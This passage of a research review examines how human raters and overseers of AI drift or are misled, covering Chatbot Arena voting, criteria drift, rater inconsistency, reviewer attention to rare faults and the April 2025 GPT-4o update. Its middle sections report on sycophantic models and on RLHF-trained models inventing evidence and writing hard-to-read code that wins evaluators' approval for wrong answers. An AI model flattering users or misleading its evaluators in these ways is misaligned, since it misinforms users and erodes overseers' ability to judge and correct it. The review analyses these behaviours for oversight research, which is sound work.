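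In the review's account of contrast, examiners seem to merge earlier performances, especially the first few, into a standard and then judge the next candidate against it. This is close to the running average in the earlier illustration, except that early performances have extra weight. Examiners also showed little insight into their own susceptibility, the kind of blind spot von Foerster described. But steady differences between examiners can be larger than any drift. In one study that Chong and colleagues cite, strictness or leniency accounted for as much as 45 percent of the variance in scores.

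Rater drift can have little effect on final results in a large testing programme. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes research by the company's staff on a school assessment that several American states used from 2016 to 2018. The researchers compared raters' scores with experts' scores on benchmark responses. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while scoring of short answers in English became slightly harsher over time. Essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's final result by less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points.

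Some of that stability probably came from raters drifting in opposite directions, so that their changes cancelled out, and some presumably came from the parts of the test that nobody scored by hand. If the raters had all drifted in the same direction, their changes would not have cancelled out.

### Voters who became harder to please

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, drifted in a single direction. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. These were either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models with published, fixed weights (the numbers that training produces).

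For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1 percent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

A growing number of demanding visitors could have caused this rise even if no one changed her mind, so Chen and colleagues also compared each voter's votes over time.

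| Comparison, always within the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All voters | 1.71 |
| Easy, single-turn requests in English | 1.30 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by the voter's date of arrival | 1.25 |

The last row shows that people who joined the site later were already stricter when they arrived. They can't have learned this from voting on the site, but they may have used other AI systems before joining. The site as a whole looks much like the earlier illustration, in which quality rises and scores stay level. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of votes in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last.

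Comparisons were much more stable. Among votes that picked one of the two answers, the stronger model's share did not change during 2024, which fits the point that severity cancels out. The share had fallen during the first months of 2023, when there was little data, and levelled off from December.

Chen and colleagues found no momentary contrast. The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison made no difference to her next verdict. The site chooses which models appear, so that strength is largely a matter of chance. A standard that rises over months but isn't affected by the last example behaves like an average over long experience, with a very small weight on each new item.

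The study is good evidence that verdicts became harsher, but its evidence about the cause is indirect. Nobody in the data spent those fifteen months without access to better AI, so there is no comparison group. Chen and colleagues instead argue by elimination. The rise in harshness persists when they control for the language, subject and difficulty of requests, for changes to the website, and for signs that a company was serving a model differently. But the data don't include the text of the requests, and people may have begun to ask harder questions in ways that the difficulty labels miss. Each "voter" is also a network address, which several people may share. And some voters may have become better at spotting flaws without wanting more from an answer.

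The flat ranking should only partly reassure a company that trains on comparisons, because voters' tastes could change without affecting the stronger model's average share of wins. A growing taste for bulleted lists, for instance, could help some strong models and hurt others. Detecting such a shift would require looking at what voters reward instead of how often the favourite wins.

### Criteria that change with the outputs

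Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers check a language model's outputs automatically. A developer chooses criteria, with suggestions from a model, and marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. Meanwhile, EvalGen drafts several automatic checks for each criterion, either as short programs or instructions to an AI judge, and keeps those that best match the developer's marks.

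This process assumes that people know their criteria before they start grading. Nine practitioners tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud, mostly on a task of extracting the names of entities from 100 tweets. Five of the nine revised their criteria as they went, adding criteria when they met a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting old ones to fit what the model was doing. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of them be proper nouns.

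One participant explained, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A rater's opinion can therefore change while their verdicts stay the same, which makes drift hard to detect from the verdicts alone.

The study had nine participants and one short session each, so it can show that such revisions happen but not how common or lasting they are. It also uses one name for two different changes. Adding a criterion for a newly discovered error makes the evaluation more demanding, while relaxing "all" to "most" makes it less demanding and moves the standard towards what the model already does. The second illustration shows this latter kind of change, with the rater and the model each moving towards the other.

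In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people and five language models to write criteria for judging answers to three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight. Each then revised or added to the criteria after reading three AI answers.

Many of the added criteria addressed mistakes in the answers. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered unsuitable, she added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other added criteria described features the answers already had. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual layout or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 1.4 about layout and 4.2 about ease of understanding. After reading an answer that opened with its verdict on a breakfast cereal, one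 dietitian required answers to give the verdict "right away". This closely resembles the hypothetical rater who came to expect an opening summary.

The experts, lay people and language models also became more alike at this stage, because they all wrote criteria about features of the same answers. The models wrote the narrowest criteria, describing only what the answers contained, while the human participants also added criteria for missing or faulty content.

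Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, a machine learning term for fitting the quirks of a particular sample. A dietitian who sees a clearly organized answer may realize that layout matters to her patients, or she may just be describing what is in front of her. The experiment can't show which, because everyone read the same three answers. A follow-up could give half of the dietitians well-organized answers and the other half plain ones with the same content. If only the first half then asked for headings, their criteria would depend on the sample. If both halves did, headings would look more like something they had cared about all along.

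Some newer tools build on the fact that raters' criteria depend on the outputs they see. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which works out scoring rules by comparing what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from outputs with other scores. This suits people who can't state their criteria in advance, but comparing outputs can't reveal a fault that all of them share.

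Raters can also merge separate criteria into a few general impressions, as people tended to do in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) when they evaluated AI answers over three rounds. They relied on surface features such as length and the number of references, and still disagreed after the researchers simplified the task. A form with eight criteria may therefore record only two or three distinct judgements.

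Criteria seem steadier when someone else supplies them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers gave each idea an overall score and scores on eight given dimensions, such as originality and clarity. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each dimension counted towards the overall score, and found no significant change in these weights between sessions. The study was small enough to miss a modest change. Still, its participants had the full list of dimensions from the start, whereas EvalGen's users were partly working out what to include.

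### Inconsistent ratings

A rater's scores can also be inconsistent without shifting in any particular direction. Each researcher in the Duke study rated one human-written idea in both sessions. The idea was mixed in with AI-generated ones, and the researchers didn't know they would see it again. The agreement between the two overall scores was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues could be confident that a researcher's view had changed only if her score moved by about 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

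The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. The study is therefore stronger evidence of noisy judgement than of the drift named in its title.

Zhang and colleagues used the first session's ratings to tune a system that selects AI-generated ideas, and its selections scored 0.29 points higher in the second session. The gain disappeared when they subtracted each person's change in rating on the repeated idea, and they conclude that tuning to one round of ratings gives only temporary improvement. But the correction relies on a single noisy score per person and session, and the corrected result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45. It would be safer to conclude that we can't tell whether the tuning worked, which is a good reason to repeat more than one item.

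Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured the same kind of inconsistency in two collections of human ratings made for AI research. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, where people score AI answers, 19.9 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 35.7 percent of 673 pairs were inconsistent.

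The second figure is too high as a measure of self-contradiction, because four of the seven pairs of requests in PluriHarms differed in how harmful they were. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, the two ratings still differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

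In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of 44 large discrepancies between ratings of identical items to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers people give because someone asked, though they have no opinion. The reply to "Hello" is a convincing example, since it's hard to say what a score of 50 for it would mean.

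Ghafouri and colleagues also left out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. This difference may come partly from the scale, because if someone rates nearly everything close to 100, their ratings can't vary much. The researchers acknowledge that it's unclear whether leaving raters out improves a reward model.

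Companies need to know whether disagreements like these mostly go one way, because collecting more ratings helps with random inconsistency but may not help at all with a shift that many raters share.

### Why a shared shift survives averaging

Suppose each rater's score is off by about 20 points, in a random direction and independently of the others. The average of *n* raters is then off by about 20/√*n*, which is 2 points for 100 raters and 0.2 for 10,000. Now suppose that every rater has also become 5 points stricter. This lowers the average by 5 points whether there are 100 raters or 10,000. Adding raters reduces the random error but not this shift, so the company becomes more confident in a wrong number.

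Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to raters' working conditions. They suggest that long exposure to stress or distressing material might lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. If a fraction *f* of comparisons comes from raters in that state, and the state adds *δ* to the probability of choosing the supportive answer, the company observes

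observed probability = original probability + *fδ*

With *f* = 0.2 and *δ* = 0.15, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula, so hiring more of them under the same conditions doesn't reduce the 3-point shift.

A reward model that fits this perfectly gives the supportive answer a lead of about 0.12. Training the language model can then enlarge the effect. In the idealized case, training multiplies the odds of the supportive answer by e^(0.12/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With an illustrative *λ* of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so two answers that were equally likely would end up at about 77% and 23%.

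Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of material may also make similar errors. These shared errors don't change the 3-point shift, but they make it harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 gives about 48, so the thousand raters provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. A company that checks quality by looking for raters who disagree with their colleagues would miss the shift, since raters whose scores have shifted together still agree.

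These numbers are illustrations. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for an audit but reports no measured effect. Its evidence that the work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, who remove violent or abusive material from websites, and it describes direct evidence from people who rank AI answers as limited. It also predicts that a rater's preference for unconditionally supportive answers grows with her total exposure to distressing content, which only a company with records for individual raters could test. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable within sessions and over time, after auditors accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

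The Chatbot Arena votes show that a large population can shift together, and they also provide a way to correct for the shift. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's extra harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it from a given model's results, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. But that shift was mostly in strictness, which comparisons remove anyway. A growing preference for emotional support would be a change in criteria and would affect the results of comparisons.

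### Paid raters over time

No published study has followed paid RLHF raters over weeks or months while keeping the outputs fixed. Chatbot Arena comes closest, but its voters are members of the public who ask their own questions, follow no guidelines and leave when they like. Paid raters might drift less, because they have written instructions and supervisors who check their work, or more, because they may see more answers in a week than a casual visitor sees in a year. We cannot tell which from the exam studies or the Arena study.

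Little data exists for such a study. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. Without repeated items, researchers can't tell whether a rater has changed or was given different work.

Repeating a single item wouldn't be enough, because in the Duke study one repeated idea could reveal a change in an individual only if the change exceeded about 4.4 points out of 10. If the errors on different items are independent, 25 repeated items would lower that threshold to about 0.9 points. For a rater who compares two hundred pairs a day, 25 repeats spread over a month would take up well under 1 percent of her time, though she might recognize some of them and repeat her old answer from memory.

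## How persuasive and agreeable answers change the judge

If raters favour answers that look right or agree with the user, training produces more such answers, and later raters have to judge answers selected for being appealing. A rater may then approve more mistakes even though her standards haven't changed, or the answers may change her standards and beliefs.

### How training increases agreement

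Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the example of a user who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. A sycophantic answer would accept the premise that they lie instead of correcting it.

Some raters will prefer the agreeing answer, perhaps because they share the belief or didn't check it. The reward model then scores agreeing answers higher, and training multiplies the odds of agreement, as it did for supportive answers in the earlier example. If all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers share a lower one, the multiplier is e^(*β* × difference in score). Here *β*, the inverse of the earlier penalty strength *λ*, measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

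Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons, which gives it a lead of 0.2. If the original model agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time and *β* is 10, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 7.4, and the trained model agrees 76 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such leads were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every setup they tried.

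When scores vary within each group, the share of agreeing answers rises by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

where *p* is the original share, and *A* and *C* are the averages of e^(*β* × score) over agreeing and correcting answers. If the original model almost never agrees with false claims, *p* is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose that before training, half of the model's answers correct the user and score 1. The other half agree with the user. Of these, 99 percent score 0, and 1 percent are so charming that they score 3. Light training (*β* = 1) reduces agreement from 50 to about 30 percent, but heavy training (*β* = 4) raises it to 97 percent. A company that tested the model only early in training would wrongly conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy.

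Raters in the next round also have less chance to reward a correction, because they can't choose one when both answers agree with the false claim. In the example where agreement rises from 30 to 76 percent, this happens in 9 percent of randomly drawn pairs before training and 58 percent afterwards.

Feedback from ordinary users can push in the same direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant and flagged those that risked weakening the user's judgement or control. Among rated conversations, the flagged ones had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This shows what users reward in the short term, but it can't show whether their standards had changed.

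### Fooled raters and changed raters

A fooled rater applies the same standard as before but reaches the wrong verdict. For example, she still wants genuine sources but approves an invented one because it looks real. A changed rater has a different standard or belief. She may have stopped caring about sources, which would be criteria drift, or she may now believe the false claim that the invented source supported.

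More time or better evidence helps a rater who has been fooled. If she learns that a cited source doesn't exist, she will reverse her verdict by her own standard. She will also score an anchor set of fixed answers as she did before, because those answers are no more deceptive than they were. A rater whose standard has changed may score the anchor set differently, and she may judge differently even when no AI is involved. More time won't necessarily help her, since she could spend it applying the new standard more carefully.

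### Wrong answers that win approval

The best-known evidence that raters can be fooled comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared people's verdicts on answers from the same models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

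The researchers took the correct answers from people who had worked without a time limit. They trained the reading model in two ways, either on earlier evaluations of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings for programming, but had observed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
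|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluations | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first reading condition, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

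The trained reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests, and the model's faulty programs often passed these. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that the trained model's answers were harder to judge. It gives no evidence that the evaluators themselves had changed, although the paper describes the result as a weakening of people's ability to evaluate. The same evaluators judged answers from both versions of the model without knowing which was which, and they did worse on the trained version's answers. Their effort didn't fall either, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and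 wrote slightly more tests.

The models were also very small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often people misjudge a model from 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

*Plausibility as Failure*, a small study from 2025, suggests that practice alone may not protect evaluators. Three academic researchers judged answers from four chatbots in three rounds, in separate months. Over the first two rounds they became more familiar with the criteria, but their judgements didn't necessarily become more accurate. The last round included questions about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. One chatbot correctly said the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field.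 The researchers who analysed the answers considered this list speculative and misleading, but none of the three evaluators reported the problem.

The evidence that evaluators did not improve is weak, because the questions and scoring forms changed in every round and the last questions were deliberately misleading. They could have improved and still missed more errors. Including some questions of equal difficulty in each round would have shown whether they had.

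### Answers that change people's views

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how people rated sycophantic answers and how the answers affected their judgement. They asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version. Compared with the others, this group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers about 9 percent higher in quality.

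In a second experiment, 804 people each read one answer to a made-up conflict in which other people had judged the user to be at fault. The sycophantic answer raised their rating of how right the user was by about 2 points, and they again rated its quality higher.

These people may have been both changed and fooled. If a chatbot convinces someone who wants sound advice that she was right, she will sincerely rate its advice as sound, even if her standard for good advice hasn't changed. But she may also have rated the answer highly because it was pleasant to read, and the experiments can't separate the two reasons. Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations, so they may have less to gain from flattery.

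An AI system can also influence people without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences always favored one side. They were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue for that side.

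In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of participants whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote without an assistant. The effects on opinion were small (*d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). Participants had written 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so they weren't just accepting whatever the assistant wrote. Even when the assistant opposed their view, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

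That experiment didn't record opinions in advance, but a later one did. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in *Science Advances* with 2,582 participants. In one of its two experiments, 1,097 people gave their opinions on topics such as fracking, then wrote about them weeks later. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its side, while the opinions of unassisted writers didn't change.

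In the other experiment, about standardized testing in schools, opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They shifted even among the roughly 30 percent of writers who accepted none of the suggestions, and a plain list of the same arguments had less effect. The two studies share four researchers, so this isn't a fully independent replication. The result is most relevant to overseers who draft their assessments with an AI assistant, since their position is much like the writers', and less relevant to raters who only click on the better answer.

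### A bias that people learn from AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an AI system and then to other people, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people called 53 percent of all the sets sad. An image-recognition model trained on these judgements called 65 percent of new sets sad.

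Fifty new participants first did the task alone and called 49.9 percent of the sets sad. For each of 300 more sets, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. In their first answers, they called an average of 56.3 percent of these sets sad (*d* = 0.84, a large effect). They gave each first answer before seeing the AI's, so they can't simply have copied it. Glickman and Sharot also varied where the answers came from and what they told participants about the source.

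| Actual source | What participants were told | "More sad", first → last 50 trials | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% → 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% → 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% → 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Other people | Another person | No clear change (average 51.5%) | 11.3% |

People therefore learned more bias when the answers were more biased and when they believed the answers came from an AI. The AI label especially affected whether they changed their own answer when they disagreed.

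The AI had exaggerated the original bias because the human judgements were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it called every set sad, because always giving the more common label produces the fewest errors when labels contain no information about the faces. A reward model that predicts probabilities would learn a 53–47 preference as 53–47, but training a language model towards the highest scores can still push the preference towards 100–0.

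In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, their own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to people's initial estimates and errors, the two algorithms had equal influence, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

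Pictures from a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, also made people's judgments more biased. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. After seeing these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

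These experiments are good evidence that an AI system can change a person's own judgements. They are weaker evidence of a feedback loop that keeps amplifying these changes, because the researchers didn't train a new AI on the changed judgements and repeat the process. The participants also weren't overseeing the AI, since they judged faces and dots and their verdicts had no effect on what the AI did next.

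### How long the changes last

To find out whether an AI has changed someone, researchers have to test that person without it. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people made more stereotyped choices when AI recommendations reinforced gender stereotypes, and the pattern reversed when the recommendations challenged those stereotypes. But people could see the recommendations as they chose, so they may have followed the advice without changing their minds.

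In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. For 60 pictures, they had advice from an AI that was always wrong about samples with 40 percent dark and 60 percent light cells. They then classified 25 pictures without the AI.

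Students who got no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 percent of the critical samples with its advice and 19 percent later, without it. They misclassified only 3 percent of the mirror-image samples, which had 60 percent dark cells, when working unaided, so they had apparently kept some of the AI's error. They also estimated the AI's error rate more accurately than the other groups did, so knowing roughly how often it was wrong didn't protect them.

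Warnings have had mixed results. Students who had read that 20 percent of the AI's advice was wrong misclassified 13 percent of the critical samples with advice and 7 percent in the unaided phase, where the difference between groups could be due to chance. In a second experiment, a more general warning reduced the acquired bias.

In the *Science Advances* study of writing assistants, however, warnings made no difference, whether people read them before or after writing. The tasks may explain this, since a student who distrusts the AI can check it by counting cells, but someone writing about fracking has no such check on her own opinion. The reason for distrust may also matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested 2,144 Americans and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people read that its training data favoured the opposing party.

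None of this establishes how long the changes last. Glickman and Sharot leave the question open, and Dolan reports that the study of writing assistants measured only short-term effects. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants judged the unaided pictures straight after the assisted ones. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The case study is closer to real work, but it covers only one group, so it isn't evidence of how common such changes are. Even an effect that fades overnight could matter for a rater who sees AI answers every working day, because the next day's answers would renew it.

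### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

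Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were reason enough to hold the update back. It went ahead because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision "the wrong call".

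Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and user tests looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

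Most of what went wrong before the release looks like poor measurement. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at that moment. A user who enjoys flattery and clicks thumbs-up has reported her reaction accurately, so she is neither fooled nor changed. OpenAI mistakenly treated her reaction as evidence that the answer was good for her. The model may have fooled other users by persuading them that a bad plan was good, but OpenAI published no figures on this.

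The accounts contain little evidence that the overseers had changed before the release. Nobody reported asking users to judge the same answers before and after spending time with the new model, which was available for only a few days. The testers' standards seem to have been steady enough for some of them to notice that something was off. The company might have come to rely more on user tests over its earlier updates, but it didn't describe how it had weighed them before.

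The clearest change in an overseer came after the release, when OpenAI deliberately revised its reasons for stopping a launch. Its users had changed too. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A thumbs-up may be a reasonable measure of a recipe, since the user can taste the result, but it is a much poorer measure of advice about leaving a marriage.

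## What rare failures do to a reviewer's attention

A model can also change its reviewers by failing less often. A reviewer stays alert for invented sources if one answer in three contains one, but if only one in a thousand does, she may stop looking for them or start objecting to sources that are merely old. Psychologists have found both reactions in laboratory experiments, mostly with simple pictures, and have some idea of what determines which one occurs.

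### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts a reviewer's verdicts into four kinds. Flagging a faulty output is a hit and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm and passing it is a correct pass. Her sensitivity, *d*′, and her criterion, *c*, both follow from two rates:

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

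The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. A reviewer with a higher *c* needs more evidence before she flags anything. The table shows an invented reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty.

| Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Total mistakes |
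|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 3 | 155 | 825 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 | 65 | 915 | 71 |
| 1.95 | 3 | 17 | 2 | 978 | 19 |

She is equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones in every row. She makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion of 1.95, but she then misses 17 of the 20 faults. For a fault rate *p*, the criterion that minimizes mistakes is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′, which rises as faults become rarer. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore let a larger share of faults through as the model improves. This is a bad policy only if misses do more harm than false alarms. If a miss does 49 times as much harm, the best criterion in this example returns to 0.

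### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. Targets can be much rarer in real searches. The same paper puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 0.115 percent.

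*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a visual search in which 1 to 30 percent of trials had a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (plausible range 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could be chance, so people could apparently still tell targets from other things about as well.

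The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Caruso and colleagues found about 140 qualifying comparisons, but fewer than half had usable data. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals don't publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments explain the pattern better than publication bias does, and they doubt unpublished results would overturn the effect. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5 percent of trials. Few went below 1 percent, though a good model's serious failures might be that rare.

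Experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) tested how well 24 people who had checked identity cards professionally and 54 who hadn't could match faces to ID photographs. When only 10 percent of the IDs were fake, both groups accepted a larger share of the fakes than when half were. When only 10 percent were genuine, they wrongly rejected more of the genuine ones.

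### Seeing more of what is rare

Other experiments found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue. The students judged whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgements of students who saw a steady mix didn't change.

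Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change, because the concept "blue" had widened as its examples became rare. To stop it, they told people that blue dots would definitely become less common, told them to be consistent, and paid them to be consistent, but none of these worked. The effect also appeared when the change was sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, the concept narrowed.

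The same thing happened with more complex material. People judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral ones as threatening. In the experiment closest to AI oversight, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to approve 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

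In these studies, nobody could say for certain where blue ends or which ambiguous proposal a board should reject, so although the later verdicts were inconsistent with the earlier ones, they weren't necessarily worse. Either way, Levari and colleagues conclude, people who work to reduce a problem may fail to notice that they are succeeding, because they judge each new case against a background they have improved.

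### How feedback changes the effect

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports both effects with the same dots. The analysis covered 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback on every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent after the first 200. People then became less likely to call a given dot blue if they were getting feedback, and more likely to if they weren't.

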